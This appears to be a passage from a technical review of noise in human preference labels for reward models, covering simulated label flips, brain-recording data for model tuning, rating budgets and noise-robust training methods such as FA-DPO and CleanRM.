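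### Do simulated flips resemble human error?

Coste and colleagues chose to flip 25% of labels because annotators often disagree about 25% of the time or more. But two people who make independent mistakes at rate ε disagree with probability 2ε(1 − ε). A disagreement rate of 25% therefore implies a flip rate of only 15%, the rate that Dai and colleagues tested. Flipping 25% of labels corresponds to a disagreement rate of 37.5%, near the upper end of the range for early preference datasets.

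Dubois and colleagues measured how often one label differed from the majority of three others. The rate was 35% for people, 10% for a single GPT-4 prompt and 26% for a pool of 13 simulated annotators. Flipping some of the pool's labels raised its rate to 43%, which made the simulated annotators less consistent than the people they imitated.

Uniform flips also reverse obvious choices as often as close ones, whereas human choices are least consistent when two answers are close in quality, as *Clone-Robust AI Alignment* (2025) and Lian and colleagues both note. In one pair from HH-RLHF, a user asks for a singer's home address, and one reply refuses while the other supplies an address. Flipping 25% of labels uniformly would make the reply with the address the preferred one in a quarter of such pairs, though few careful annotators would choose it.

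Such close pairs are common. The crowdworkers in *AlpacaFarm* called one answer only slightly better in about 18% of their choices, though they were told to use that option as rarely as possible. *When Data is the Algorithm* (2025) scored several preference datasets with an independent reward model and found that most pairs in HelpSteer contained two answers of similar quality.

Reversing a close choice should do less harm than reversing a clear one, because the two answers are almost equally good. Uniform flips may therefore exaggerate the overoptimization that human mistakes cause. But Gao and colleagues found that flips concentrated on close pairs did about as much damage to DPO as uniform flips. DPO has no separate reward model to exploit, so their result may not hold for methods that use one.

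Randomly flipping labels also fails to imitate stable differences between raters. *Capturing Individual Human Preferences with Reward Features* (2025) describes an experiment by Dumoulin and colleagues with two sets of preferences about length. In one, a single rater liked both short and long answers but not medium ones. In the other, one rater liked short answers and another liked long ones. Models trained on the two sets behaved very differently. The two raters in the second set would give conflicting labels whenever they compared a short answer with a long one, without either making a mistake.

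The most important difference is that human errors often lean in one direction. *Understanding Impact of Human Feedback via Influence Functions* (2025) describes a method for finding labels in HH-RLHF that favoured an answer for its length or for agreeing with the user. People who couldn't see the original labels then judged the pairs again, and the paper concludes that such biases are not uncommon. Some of these judges were the paper's authors, so an outside group should repeat the check. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026) raises the possibility that changes in a rater's state during a session, such as tiredness, shift many labels in the same direction. New raters working under the same conditions could repeat the shift.

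A reward model can also strengthen a slight bias. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (2025) compares how strongly superficial features of an answer correlate with people's choices and with those of four reward models. A much higher correlation for the models would mean that training had turned a small irregularity in the labels into a strong preference. Duan and colleagues tested a standard reward model on pairs where the worse answer had deliberately been made longer and better formatted, and its scores had a correlation of 0.49 with length.

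A consistent preference for longer answers could produce the same rise and fall as randomly flipped labels. Answers would improve while the extra length added useful detail, then get worse as it became padding. Dubois and colleagues showed that random flips can reproduce the pattern seen with human labels, but they didn't test whether a consistent bias would too. Their results therefore can't show how much of the decline came from random mistakes and how much from the crowdworkers' shared preference for longer answers.

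## What can training extract from brain recordings?

When a person chooses between two answers, a developer learns which one they picked but little about how they decided. Brain recordings might provide some of that missing information, because they capture brain activity while a person processes a story, an answer or an action. They are also much noisier than ratings. Small speech and language models have still learned from them, but it is less clear that the models learned anything they couldn't have got from text at lower cost.

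### The case for brain data

In the research roadmap *NeuroAI for AI Safety* (2024), Mineault, Zanichelli and colleagues point out that a model can copy people's decisions through a shortcut and then fail badly in an unfamiliar situation. They suggest using brain data for process supervision, which trains a model on the steps that lead to an answer as well as the answer itself. They expect this to help most where people find it hard to label or explain what they do, such as when making a moral judgment or avoiding a car accident. Another target is hidden states, such as intent or deceit, that may not match a person's behaviour.

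In the roadmap, Mineault and colleagues also advise collecting brain data on a large scale only if it contains information that behaviour can't reveal or supplies information more cheaply than behaviour does. The second condition is hard to meet because crowdworkers can supply ratings cheaply and with less noise. Since random error mainly increases the amount of data needed, they recommend recording a few people for tens of hours each, and ideally hundreds. In one such project, Courtois NeuroMod, people watched roughly 50 hours of the television series *Friends*.

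### How noisy are the recordings?

*Toward a realistic model of speech processing in the brain* (Millet, Caucheteux and colleagues, 2022) estimated noise ceilings for 290 people who listened to stories in an fMRI scanner, by predicting each person's recording from the average of the other listeners' recordings. Squaring a ceiling gives the approximate reliability of one recording. The paper also measured how well a speech model, wav2vec 2.0, predicted the recordings.

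| Brain area | Noise ceiling | Implied reliability | Speech model's correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| All voxels, on average | 0.117 | 0.014 | 0.025 |
| Tenth of voxels with the highest ceilings | 0.219 | 0.048 | 0.089 |
| Heschl's gyrus, where the cortex first processes sound | 0.287 | 0.082 | 0.214 |
| Inferior frontal gyrus, a language area | 0.149 | 0.022 | 0.034 |

For comparison, a single rating in the SCRIBE study had a reliability of 0.24 to 0.40. By the Spearman–Brown formula, raising the average voxel's reliability to 0.5 would take 72 recordings, or 11 in Heschl's gyrus. The true reliability is probably somewhat higher, because the average includes areas that have little to do with listening, and a ceiling based on other people's responses leaves out any response that is stable in one person but not shared.

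The speech model reached only about a fifth of the average ceiling, so noise isn't the only limit. In Heschl's gyrus it reached 74%, but an untrained network with random weights reached 67%. Most of the predictable response in that area seems to follow simple properties of sound, so a high score there is weak evidence that a model processes language as people do.

Mineault and colleagues compare recording methods by how many bits per second researchers have decoded from them. The table lists their figures alongside the main practical problems.

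| Method | Decoded information (bits per second) | Main problems for training |
|---|---|---|
| fMRI | 3.2 for identifying images, 7.0 for text | Slow signal and expensive scanners |
| EEG (electrodes on the scalp) | 1.3 for free spelling, 16.9 for spelling with flickering targets | Interference from face and jaw movements, poor contact through hair |
| Implanted electrodes | 6.6 for handwriting, 8.0 for moving a cursor, 8.7 and 13.3 for speech | Few patients, with electrodes in different places |

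They estimate that speech conveys 39 bits per second and cite a limit of about 10 for many other kinds of behaviour. The high EEG figure comes from a setup in which each option on a screen flickers at its own rate, so the EEG shows which one the person is looking at. This setup wouldn't help record someone's reaction to a chatbot's answer. Hanley, Yeh and colleagues (2026), in *Training Data Governance for Brain Foundation Models*, add that noisy data has held back sales of wearable EEG devices.

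These rates are not noise ceilings, and the tasks differ too much for a strict ranking. The roadmap's goal is to find information in brain recordings that is missing from behaviour, but a high rate shows only that a recording is clear enough to use. A decoder that recovers handwriting from a brain implant, for example, recovers letters that a healthy person could have typed.

### How brain-tuning works

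Moussa, Klakow and Toneva (2024), in *Improving Semantic Understanding in Speech Language Models via Brain-tuning*, gave the method its name. They used fMRI recordings of eight people, each of whom had listened to 27 stories from the Moth Radio Hour podcast, about 6.4 hours in all. They tuned three speech models of about 90 million parameters each: wav2vec 2.0, HuBERT and the part of Whisper that processes incoming sound. The procedure has five steps:

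1. **Pair sound with brain images.** The scanner takes an image every two seconds, and the researchers match each image with the audio that came before it.
2. **Allow for the delay.** Blood flow peaks three to four seconds after the brain activity that causes it and takes another four to six seconds to subside. Each image therefore has to be matched with about ten seconds of speech.
3. **Select reliable voxels.** Using repeats of the same story, Moussa and colleagues estimated a noise ceiling for each voxel and kept those above 0.4, which left 30,000 to 50,000 voxels per person.
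4. **Predict the response.** The researchers average the model's output over the clip and add a linear layer that turns it into one prediction per voxel. Training reduces the squared difference between predicted and recorded responses by adjusting both this layer and most of the speech model.
5. **Stop early.** Training ends when the error on two held-out stories stops falling or starts to rise.

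The last step matters because the model could easily memorise noise. The added layer has 768 weights for every voxel, 23 to 38 million in total, but each person supplied only 11,543 images. Later studies reduced this risk by allowing only small, restricted changes to the speech model.

After tuning, researchers discard the added layer, freeze the speech model and fit a new encoding model to its features. The speech model's brain alignment is the correlation, adjusted for noise, between the encoding model's predictions and the recorded responses to a new story. Tuning raised the alignment of wav2vec 2.0 and HuBERT with language areas by about 30%. Whisper's alignment did not improve significantly, and neither did any model's alignment with the primary auditory cortex.

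The adjustment for noise looks doubtful. Moussa and colleagues divide each correlation by a noise ceiling that they describe as the share of explainable variance. If that description is accurate, they should have divided by the ceiling's square root, and the reported alignments are too high. Van Bree and colleagues found this mistake to be common. It affects comparisons between models less, because each voxel has the same divisor before and after tuning, but it still gives the noisiest voxels too much weight in the average.

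### Tuning on several people

Tuning a separate model for each person limits each model's data to what one person can supply. Moussa and Toneva (2025) instead trained one model on several people in *Brain-tuning Improves Generalizability and Efficiency of Brain Alignment in Speech Models*. They used a larger version of the same dataset, with eight participants, three of whom each heard 84 stories, about 16 hours of audio. They tuned wav2vec 2.0 and HuBERT on those three and kept the other five for testing. To make the brains comparable, they mapped every recording onto a standard brain surface, then used whole hearing and language regions instead of selecting voxels by reliability.

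An encoding model for a new person normally needs hours of that person's recordings. With features from the model tuned on three people, about a fifth of the recordings gave the same alignment as the full set did with the original model's features. For someone with 6.4 hours of recordings, that would be a little over an hour. A model tuned on only one person needed about twice as much. With all the data, the model tuned on three people reached up to 50% higher alignment than the original in relative terms, such as a correlation of 0.30 instead of 0.20.

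More tuning data also helped with new people. Below six hours of stories, tuning on one person worked about as well as tuning on three. Beyond six hours, only the three-person model kept improving on new people. The single-person model had presumably begun to learn responses peculiar to its participant, much as a reward model can learn the habits of the annotator who labeled the most data.

The strictest test used 16 people from another dataset who had listened to a different story. Alignment improved for them too, and the model did nearly as well as one tuned on those 16 people. So the model had learned something that held for new listeners and new material.

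Moussa and Toneva also tested the models on two tasks with recordings of spoken sentences. One was to detect which of 39 speech sounds occurred in a clip, and the other was to identify which of three sets of test sentences the clip came from. Tuned models did at least as well as the original at every amount of data, and they improved as the data grew.

### Individual responses or their average?

Averaging three people's responses makes the target more reliable, but Moussa and Toneva got better results by training on each person's response in turn than by training on the average. They suggest that averaging may discard informative signals unique to individuals.

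The mathematics of their method argues against this explanation. The model hears only the audio and has one shared output layer, so it makes the same prediction f for everyone. If n people have responses R₁ to Rₙ with an average of R̄, then

average of (Rᵢ − f)² = (R̄ − f)² + average of (Rᵢ − R̄)²

The last term measures how much the people differ from one another, and the model's predictions don't affect it. Over the whole dataset, training on individual responses therefore pulls the model towards the same predictions as training on their average. If the model has no information about whose brain it is predicting, it can't use what is unique to that brain.

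The number of updates is a more likely cause. Training on individual responses updates the model three times for each batch of audio, once per person, while training on the average updates it only once. Moussa and Toneva also tried a version that computed the error for each person separately but averaged the three errors before updating the model. That version used every individual response and still did worse than updating after each person. A fair comparison would give all the versions the same number of updates and tune the learning rate separately for each.

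This result is therefore weak evidence against averaging, but it does show that a more reliable target isn't necessarily better for training. Three noisy responses contain all the information in their average, and a model can average them as it learns.

Moussa and Toneva also tried a separate output layer for each person, which did worse than the shared layer. Separate layers could make individual responses more useful, because people's brains may respond to the same words in different places, but with only three people, each layer had a third of the data to learn from.

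### How much of the gain comes from the brain?

Any extra training can change a model, so the improvement after brain-tuning doesn't by itself show that the recordings helped. The two brain-tuning studies trained comparison models on other targets.

| Training target | Alignment with language areas | Performance on speech tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Matching brain recordings | Higher than the original for two of three models in 2024, and for both in 2025 | Better on five of six tasks in 2024 |
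| Shuffled brain recordings (2024) | Well below the original | Generally worse than the original |
| Audio of the stories only | No improvement (2025) | About the same as the original (2024) |
| Features of a larger speech model (2024) | Below the original | Equal to the original or better, but usually below brain-tuning |
| Features of the text model Llama 2 | Better than the original but always below brain-tuning (2025) | Slightly better than brain-tuning on the two tasks where brain-tuning helped most (2024) |

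The most informative control for noise is the shuffled recordings, in which Moussa and colleagues rearranged blocks of brain images so that they no longer matched the stories. The shuffled data had the same voxels and the same kind of noise, but training on them made the model worse. The gain from brain-tuning must therefore come from the link between the sound and the response. The gain should still be measured against the original model, because comparing with the model trained on shuffled data would exaggerate it.

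Shuffling can't rule out a response that follows the story but has little to do with language, such as a change in heart rate during a tense scene. Vaidya, Antonello and Huth (2026), in *Fine-tuning language encoding models on slow fMRI improves prediction for fast ECoG*, provide better evidence on this. They tuned a speech model, WavLM, on fMRI recordings of three people, then used it to predict electrocorticography (ECoG) recordings of nine other people listening to a 30-minute podcast. ECoG uses electrodes on the surface of the brain to record electrical activity rather than blood flow, so if the model had learned only the quirks of blood flow or of the scanner, tuning wouldn't have improved its ECoG predictions.

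Prediction improved slightly, most of all in the auditory cortex. The power of the error fell by 1.16% for changes in the signal slow enough for fMRI to follow, and by 0.602% for faster ones. The improvement was highly significant across 1,268 electrodes, but these were in only nine people who all heard the same podcast, so we can be less sure of the result than the significance tests imply. Each doubling of the number of stories used for tuning added about the same gain.

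Vaidya and colleagues also found that some of the fMRI signal was of little use. They compared ten scans of the same person hearing the same story and showed that most of the usable signal lies in changes that take 10 to 100 seconds. When they halved the number of images per minute, which removed the fastest and noisiest changes, the tuned models predicted ECoG almost as well as before.

These controls show that models learn something real from the recordings, but the comparison with Llama 2 leaves open whether the recordings were needed. On the two tasks where brain-tuning gave the largest gains, Llama 2's features gave slightly larger ones. In the later study, which used only those two tasks, brain-tuned models caught up as the amount of data increased. Developers can compute a text model's features for any transcript without a scanner, so brain data offers no clear practical advantage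 for these tasks.

Still, just 16 hours of recordings from each of three people matched the features of a model with 7 billion parameters, so the recordings must contain a good deal of information about language. But the hope in the roadmap was for information that is hard to get any other way, and neither study shows that the recordings provide it. The advantage over Llama 2 in brain alignment doesn't show it either, because brain-tuning trains a model specifically to predict brain responses.

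Moussa and colleagues interpret the task results as a sign that the model understands meaning better. They count the two tasks as partly semantic because tuning on a text model also helps with them. But detecting speech sounds doesn't obviously require knowing what a sentence means, and Moussa and Toneva describe the sentence-type task as a test of phonetic understanding. Brain-tuning also improved performance on a task that depends more clearly on meaning, in which the model had to match spoken requests, such as one to be woken at eight, with actions.

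The gains may not carry over to large models. In the 2024 experiments, brain-tuning improved task performance less as the speech model grew. A brain-tuned HuBERT with 90 million parameters performed almost as well as an ordinary HuBERT with 320 million. Brain-tuning is therefore less attractive to developers who can run the larger model.

### Removing what predicts the brain

Merlin and Toneva (2026), in *When Language Models Lose Their Mind*, trained language models to predict brain activity badly. They used BERT, GPT-2 and a billion-parameter version of Llama, and fMRI recordings of people reading a chapter of *Harry Potter* or stories from the Moth Radio Hour.

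Each model had two output layers, one that continued to predict words and one that learned to predict brain responses. Training then changed the language model to make the second layer's predictions worse, a technique called gradient reversal. A control model went through the same process with the brain images in shuffled order, so training had little real brain-related information to remove. Merlin and Toneva kept only pairs of models that differed significantly in brain alignment but not in their ability to predict words.

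They tested both models on more than 200 datasets covering grammar, meaning and other aspects of language. Overall, the control models did better significantly more often than the models with reduced brain alignment. The result was clear for BERT and Llama, but for GPT-2 it fell just short of significance on the *Harry Potter* data (p = 0.055) and was inconsistent on the Moth data, where the removal had worked less well. Averaged over all the models, the differences within individual areas such as grammar or meaning were not significant.

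Merlin and Toneva conclude that brain alignment is necessary for linguistic competence, but the experiment supports only the narrower claim that some of the features that predict brain responses also help with language tasks. This overlap is expected, because a reader's brain responds to the words and grammar of a text, and a language model needs to represent both. Removing those features would hurt the model's performance on language tasks even if it had learned all of them from text.

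The control is also weak because shuffled recordings give gradient reversal almost nothing to remove, so the control model probably lost much less information overall than the model with reduced brain alignment. A stricter control would remove an equal amount of information unrelated to the brain. If the model with reduced brain alignment still did worse than this control, the features that predict the brain would be unusually important.

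Merlin and Toneva also trained models to predict brain activity better. These brain-tuned models beat the control models in every setting, but gradient reversal may have damaged the controls, which could explain part of the advantage. The original, unmodified models are a more useful comparison for a developer deciding whether to collect brain data. The brain-tuned models did better than the originals in most settings but worse in some.

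Few experiments have tested the kind of information the roadmap describes. Mineault and colleagues mention one attempt to fine-tune language models on fMRI recordings of people making moral decisions. It found no benefit, which they suggest may be because there was too little data. With reliabilities as low as those in the story recordings, a small study could easily miss a real effect, so the result is only weak evidence against a benefit.

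### Brain responses as a reward

Brain signals can also replace ratings. When people see a mistake, their brains produce a characteristic electrical response, the error-related potential, which EEG can detect. A program can decode that response and turn it into a reward or penalty for a robot, so nobody has to press a button or think about a score. *Accelerating Reinforcement Learning Agent with EEG-based Implicit Human Feedback* (2020) is an early example.

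*Accelerating Reinforcement Learning via Error-Related Human Brain Signals* (2025) used EEG from twelve people who watched a robot. For each person, the researchers trained a decoder on recordings from the other eleven, so a new user wouldn't need to supply training data first. But this decoder can use only the part of the brain response that people share.

In *Aligning Humans and Robots via Reinforcement Learning from Implicit Human Feedback* (2025), a simulated robot arm had to pick up and place objects while avoiding obstacles. A robot that learned from decoded brain responses did much better than one with only a sparse reward, and about as well as one with a dense reward, which gives feedback throughout the task. *Reinforcement Learning from Implicit Neural Feedback for Human-Aligned Robot Control* (2025) describes the same approach and adds the decoded signal to the environment's reward.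 Keeping the environment's reward is sensible because it still favours finishing the task when the decoder is wrong.

A decoder's accuracy on single responses is not enough to judge it by, because mistakes are often rare. If a robot makes a mistake in 10% of its actions, a decoder that never reports a mistake is 90% accurate but useless. Rad and colleagues' measure J, the average difference in reward between correct and incorrect actions, avoids this problem because it is 0 for such a decoder.

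Suppose a better decoder detects 70% of mistakes and wrongly reports a mistake after 20% of correct actions. Correct actions then go unpenalized 80% of the time and incorrect ones 30% of the time, so J is 0.5, the same as for labels with a 25% flip rate. In 100 actions with 10 mistakes, the decoder would detect 7 mistakes and raise 18 false alarms, so 72% of its alarms would be wrong. The robot could still learn, but it would need roughly four times as much feedback as with a perfect signal.

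That estimate assumes that the decoder's errors are random. If people's brains also react to sudden movements, the decoder will penalize fast movements even when they are correct, and the robot may learn to move slowly. Muscle activity could cause similar errors if some of the robot's actions make people blink or clench their jaws. To detect such errors, researchers need to record people's reactions while the robot learns, because earlier recordings can't show how people respond to its new behaviour.

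Simulated tasks allow a further control. The simulator can record whether each action was correct, so researchers could train a second robot on correct feedback with random errors added until the feedback's J matched the decoder's. If the robot trained on brain signals did worse, the decoder's errors would be more harmful than random ones. A third robot could learn from people pressing a button whenever they saw a mistake. Pressing a button takes effort and attention, but if it gave a much higher J, a few presses could be more useful than a continuous stream of EEG.

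## What helps most: more raters, more items or better training methods?

With a fixed budget, it is usually better for training to collect one rating each on more items than several ratings each on fewer items, but a test set needs repeated ratings. Better training methods can undo part of the harm done by labeling errors, but most depend on identifying which labels are likely to be wrong, which is hard without repeated or carefully checked labels.

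### Spending 8,000 ratings

Suppose a developer can afford 8,000 ratings, each with a reliability of 0.4. A rough measure of how much a model can learn from them is

effective sample = number of items × reliability of each item's average rating

If a single rating has a reliability of 0.4, one rating on each of 8,000 items gives an effective sample of 8,000 × 0.4 = 3,200. Eight ratings on each of 1,000 items raise the reliability to 0.842, by the Spearman–Brown formula, but the effective sample is only 842. With the same number of ratings, rating more items once each gives an effective sample nearly four times as large.

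The measure comes from fitting a linear model. The variance of the learned weights is proportional to the variance that the model leaves unexplained, divided by the number of items. The unexplained variance has two parts: true differences between items that the model can't predict, and rating error. If true scores have a variance of 1, a reliability of 0.4 implies an error variance of 1.5. With k ratings per item and a model that can explain a share R² of the true variance,

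unexplained variance = (1 − R²) + 1.5/k

When R² is close to zero, this expression is 1 divided by the reliability of the average, so dividing the number of items by it gives the effective sample above. When R² is close to 1, only 1.5/k remains. Dividing the 8,000/k items by 1.5/k gives 8,000/1.5 whatever k is, so a second rating of an old item helps as much as a first rating of a new one.

The table shows how precisely a model learns its weights under three other designs, relative to single ratings of 8,000 items.

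| Share of true variance the model can explain | 4,000 items, 2 ratings each | 2,000 items, 4 ratings each | 1,000 items, 8 ratings each |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 71% | 45% | 26% |
| 50% | 80% | 57% | 36% |
| 90% | 94% | 84% | 70% |
| 99% | 99% | 98% | 96% |
| 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |

Collecting single ratings never does worse than averaging several ratings per item, but the difference can be modest. A linear model with 100 weights that could at best explain 50% of the true variance would explain about 47% on new items after training on 8,000 single ratings, and about 42% after training on 1,000 averages of eight ratings each. The difference grows with the number of weights. The formula is only a guide for language models, because they have far more weights than the number of items any budget could cover.

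Choices between two answers follow the same pattern. If 25% of choices are flipped at random, each carries a quarter as much information as a clean one, so three labels on different pairs are worth 0.75 clean labels. If three people label the same pair instead, their majority vote is right 84% of the time and is worth only 0.47 clean labels.

A dataset with one rating per item can still use many raters. The 8,000 ratings could come from 800 people who rate ten items each, which also stops the model from learning the habits of a handful of people.

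These figures are predictions. Researchers could test them directly by training two copies of the same reward model, one on 8,000 single labels and the other on 1,000 majority votes of eight, then comparing them on new pairs that many people have judged.

### Why test sets need repeated ratings

Suppose a model's scores have a true correlation of 0.90 with people's average opinion. If each test item has a single rating with a reliability of 0.4, the measured correlation will be 0.57, however many items the test has. The developer also can't distinguish this model from one with a true correlation of 0.57 and error-free ratings, because reliability can't be estimated from one rating per item. If each item has the average of eight ratings instead, the measured correlation rises to 0.83, and the developer can use the individual ratings to estimate the highest correlation any model could reach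 on the test.

Repeated ratings also make the correction for noise less sensitive to errors in the reliability estimate. If the true correlation is 0.90 and the developer takes the single-rating reliability to be 0.35 instead of 0.40, the corrected correlation is 0.96 with single ratings and 0.92 with averages of eight.

Ranking two models is an exception, because random errors shrink the gap between them but don't reverse it. Single labels on more items therefore detect the gap most efficiently, as in training. But the developer also needs to know how much the model can still improve and which answers it got wrong. *TASTE* used one researcher's preference as the correct answer for each of its 92 pairs, which is partly why its ceiling was so uncertain. A reasonable compromise is to collect many ratings for each of a few hundred test items and one rating for each of the rest.

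### When repeats are worth buying for training

The budget calculation assumed that new items cost nothing. If they are expensive, the best number of ratings per item is

k = √( (cost of an item / cost of a rating) × (error variance / unexplained true variance) )

If reliability is 0.4 and the model explains little, an item that costs six times as much as a rating should get √(6 × 1.5) = 3 ratings. For the same money, this gives about 30% more precision than one rating per item. The time a rater spends reading an item counts toward the cost of the rating, not the item. In *TASTE*, for example, the ratings cost more than the AI-written proposals.

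Another reason to buy repeat ratings is that they help identify careless raters. Suppose half of 8,000 choices come from people who click at random and the other half are error-free. Together they carry as much information as 2,000 error-free choices. Removing the careless raters would leave 4,000 error-free choices, or 3,600 if finding them used a tenth of the budget.

Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *How Humans Help LLMs*, compare two ways to find them. A company can ask an expert to judge some of the same pairs, or it can show the annotator some pairs twice. In their model, an annotator pays attention to a share η of the pairs and guesses on the rest:

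agreement with the expert = ½ + c × η/2

agreement with own earlier choice = ½ + (1 − δ) × η/2

Here c measures how strongly the expert and an attentive annotator tend to choose the same answer. It is 1 if they always do, and 0.25 if each picks the more popular answer 75% of the time. δ is how often an attentive annotator's second choice is no better than a guess.

Suppose the company wants to tell an annotator who pays attention 95% of the time from one who does so 80% of the time. With c at 0.25, the two annotators agree with the expert on 61.9% and 60.0% of pairs, and it takes about 2,700 checks to separate those rates by two standard errors. With δ at 0.1, they repeat 92.8% and 86.0% of their own choices, and about 80 repeats are enough to separate them by the same margin. When Liu and colleagues applied their theory to real preference data, they found that even an ideal expert would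 need 100 to 500 checks per annotator on three of four datasets.

Their case for repeats depends on δ being small, and it isn't always. In the three-day retest from *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling*, people repeated 68% of their choices. Even if they were all fully attentive, δ would be 0.64, and the company would need about 1,200 repeats. It should therefore repeat clear pairs, on which an attentive person rarely changes their answer. Someone who always picks the longer answer will still pass, because that habit is consistent.

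Liu and colleagues also prove that, as the number of checks grows, a bonus that rises steadily with the repeat rate approaches the ideal contract faster than an all-or-nothing bonus does. The result is theoretical, and a real bonus might lead people to memorise their answers.

The calculation also changes when some items are noisier than others. If half of the 8,000 items have an error variance of 0.5 and the other half 2.5, the average is still 1.5. But a developer who knows which items are noisier can give them less weight, which raises the effective sample from 3,200 to about 3,800.

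Developers can also guess which pairs are noisy without paying for repeat labels. Lin, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Data with High and Consistent Preference Difference Are Better for Reward Model*, trained a first reward model on HH-RLHF and sorted pairs by the gap between the two answers' scores. GPT-4 then judged 512 pairs 12 times each. It gave the same verdict every time on more than half of the pairs in the fifth with the largest gaps, and on fewer than 40% in the fifth with the smallest. Lin and colleagues report that dropping pairs with small gaps improved the final language models, as judged by GPT-4. More items therefore help only if their labels carry some signal. But a pair can also have a small gap because the first reward model missed a factual error, and a reward model trained without such pairs would still miss that kind of error.

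Finally, a developer may want to know how opinion splits on a particular pair. Lin and colleagues calculate that it takes up to 97 labels to estimate the share who prefer A, within 10 percentage points and at 95% confidence. At that rate, the whole budget of 8,000 labels would cover only 82 pairs. They take this as a reason to filter data instead of relabelling it, but far fewer labels per pair are needed if a model only has to predict the split from what similar pairs have in common.

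### Getting more from each judgment

Asking how much better one answer is than another gives more information from the same items and raters. In HelpSteer2 and HelpSteer3, annotators used seven levels, from −3 (A much worse) through 0 (about equal) to +3 (A much better). Earlier methods for using such levels relied on hand-picked numbers, for example by weighting strong preferences three times as heavily as slight ones.

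Afsharrad, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Binary Preferences*, let the model learn where one level ends and the next begins. Suppose the boundaries lie at score gaps of 0.5, 1.5 and 3, with matching negative ones. If A scores one point above B, the model predicts these responses:

| Response | Probability |
|---|---|
| A much better | 12% |
| A better | 26% |
| A slightly better | 24% |
| About equal | 20% |
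| B better, by any amount | 18% |

A rating of "slightly better" therefore supports a small gap between the two scores, and a tie supports a gap near zero. In the ordinary Bradley–Terry model, every recorded win widens the gap.

On the RewardBench benchmark, a model trained this way made 282 errors, while a standard model trained only on which answer won made 433. This is good evidence for recording the strength of preferences, though it comes from one base model and one training set. Afsharrad and colleagues also report that the average score gap in the model's errors was 87% smaller, but this may only reflect a smaller scoring scale, because the new method limits how large its boundaries can grow.

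The advantage over the hand-picked methods is less clear. The version with symmetric boundaries had the best average in seven of 12 comparisons, which covered three base models, two training sets and two benchmarks. Averaged over models and training sets, it was 1.0 percentage point ahead of the best older method on one benchmark and 1.8 ahead on the other. Its scores hardly changed when Afsharrad and colleagues introduced a consistent mistake by shifting every label by one level, because the learned boundaries could move too.

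A tie option also keeps guesses out of the data. Suppose annotators have no preference on 20% of 8,000 pairs and choose without error on the rest. If they must pick a side, the data are worth 0.8² × 8,000 = 5,120 clean choices. If they can mark a tie and the developer discards those pairs, 6,400 clean choices remain. The gain disappears if people mark ties to avoid hard decisions. The HelpSteer experiments don't separate the value of the tie option from that of the other levels.

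The evidence for clearer rubrics is weaker. The three psychiatrists had a detailed rubric and trained together but still disagreed about what a disclaimer required. A clearer rubric probably helps most when interviews have revealed a specific gap like that one.

### Correcting for one flip rate

The earliest noise-robust methods for preference training assume that every label has the same chance ε of being wrong. Label smoothing, which Eric Mitchell adapted to DPO in 2023, treats each recorded choice as correct with probability 1 − ε. If ε is 0.1, training stops widening the gap between two answers once the model gives the recorded choice a 90% probability. This discourages the model from memorising individual labels.

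Flip-rate correction, which Chowdhury, Kini and Natarajan adapted to DPO in 2024, goes further. It replaces the usual loss with

corrected loss = [ (1 − ε) × loss for the recorded choice − ε × loss for the opposite choice ] / (1 − 2ε)

Averaged over random flips, the corrected loss equals the loss on clean labels. When ε is 0.25, it is 1.5 times the loss for the recorded choice minus half the loss for the opposite one. The correction removes a bias but makes training noisier, because the larger multipliers also magnify chance variation.

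Neither method can do much about ranking, since uniform flips leave the order of the answers mostly intact.

### Errors that vary by item

Xu, Ye and colleagues (2025), in *When Human Preferences Flip*, estimate a separate flip rate for each pair. Their method, FA-DPO, alternates between updating the language model and updating a small second model that predicts the flip rate from features such as the lengths of the answers. A pair with an estimated flip rate of 50% has no effect on training, and above 50% the method treats the recorded choice as reversed.

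They tested it by flipping labels in UltraFeedback and training Pythia-1B, a language model with a billion parameters. The table shows accuracy on unflipped test pairs.

| Labels flipped | Standard DPO | Label smoothing | Flip-rate correction | FA-DPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 68.2% | 67.2% | 70.1% | 73.1% |
| 20% | 58.6% | 59.0% | 61.7% | 69.8% |
| 40% | 51.9% | 53.9% | 47.7% | 70.8% |

FA-DPO was no less accurate with 40% of labels flipped than with 20%, but the test favoured it. Xu and colleagues flipped a label whenever a formula based on features of the pair exceeded a threshold. The flips therefore all fell on recognisable kinds of pairs, and a method that recognised those pairs could undo most of the flips. The result without added flips is closer to ordinary use. There, FA-DPO was 4.8 points more accurate than standard DPO, but the language model trained with it gave no better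 answers than standard DPO's in head-to-head comparisons.

Noisy choices alone don't show which labels are wrong. If people truly prefer A 80% of the time and 10% of labels are flipped, A wins 74% of recorded choices. A would also win 74% if people preferred it only 20% of the time and 90% of labels were flipped. FA-DPO tries to solve this by first letting the language model learn the most general patterns in the data, then treating exceptions as likely errors. But if annotators sincerely dislike long answers on one topic, FA-DPO may mistake that preference for an error and correct it.

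### A small set of clean labels

Pan, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *CleanRM*, use a few trusted labels to settle that ambiguity. Their method is for labels on single answers, such as a thumbs up or down. It has three steps:

1. **Guess the flip rates.** A small network looks at each answer and predicts two rates: how often people reject a good answer like this one, and how often they accept a bad one.
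2. **Compare with the clean labels.** The method uses those rates to estimate what the noisy labels would have been without errors. It then adjusts the rates until the estimates resemble the clean labels on similar answers. For this it uses optimal transport, which measures how much one set of points must move to match another.
3. **Train the reward model.** The loss works like flip-rate correction but uses each answer's own two rates.

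Pan and colleagues kept 5% of the training labels clean, flipped some of the rest, and measured how much of the variance in clean test labels each model explained. A negative figure means the model did worse than always predicting the average.

| Dataset | No correction | One flip rate for all | Best earlier method | CleanRM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HelpSteer | −0.19 | 0.10 | 0.29 | 0.34 |
| UltraFeedback | 0.38 | 0.42 | 0.47 | 0.48 |
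| PKU-SafeRLHF | 0.65 | 0.69 | 0.77 | 0.80 |

Estimating a rate for each answer clearly beat using one rate for all. The gain over the best of 20 earlier methods was smaller, between 0.01 and 0.05. Language models trained with the better reward models were also safer. Qwen3-8B scored 0.67 on the safety benchmark HarmBench after training with the uncorrected reward model, 0.75 with the best earlier method and 0.79 with CleanRM.

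The noise was again simulated. A reward model trained on the clean labels set the probability that each label would flip, so the flip rates followed a pattern that another reward model can easily learn. Human errors may be less regular. The main comparison also leaves out a model trained on the clean 5% alone, which would show how much the noisy labels added.

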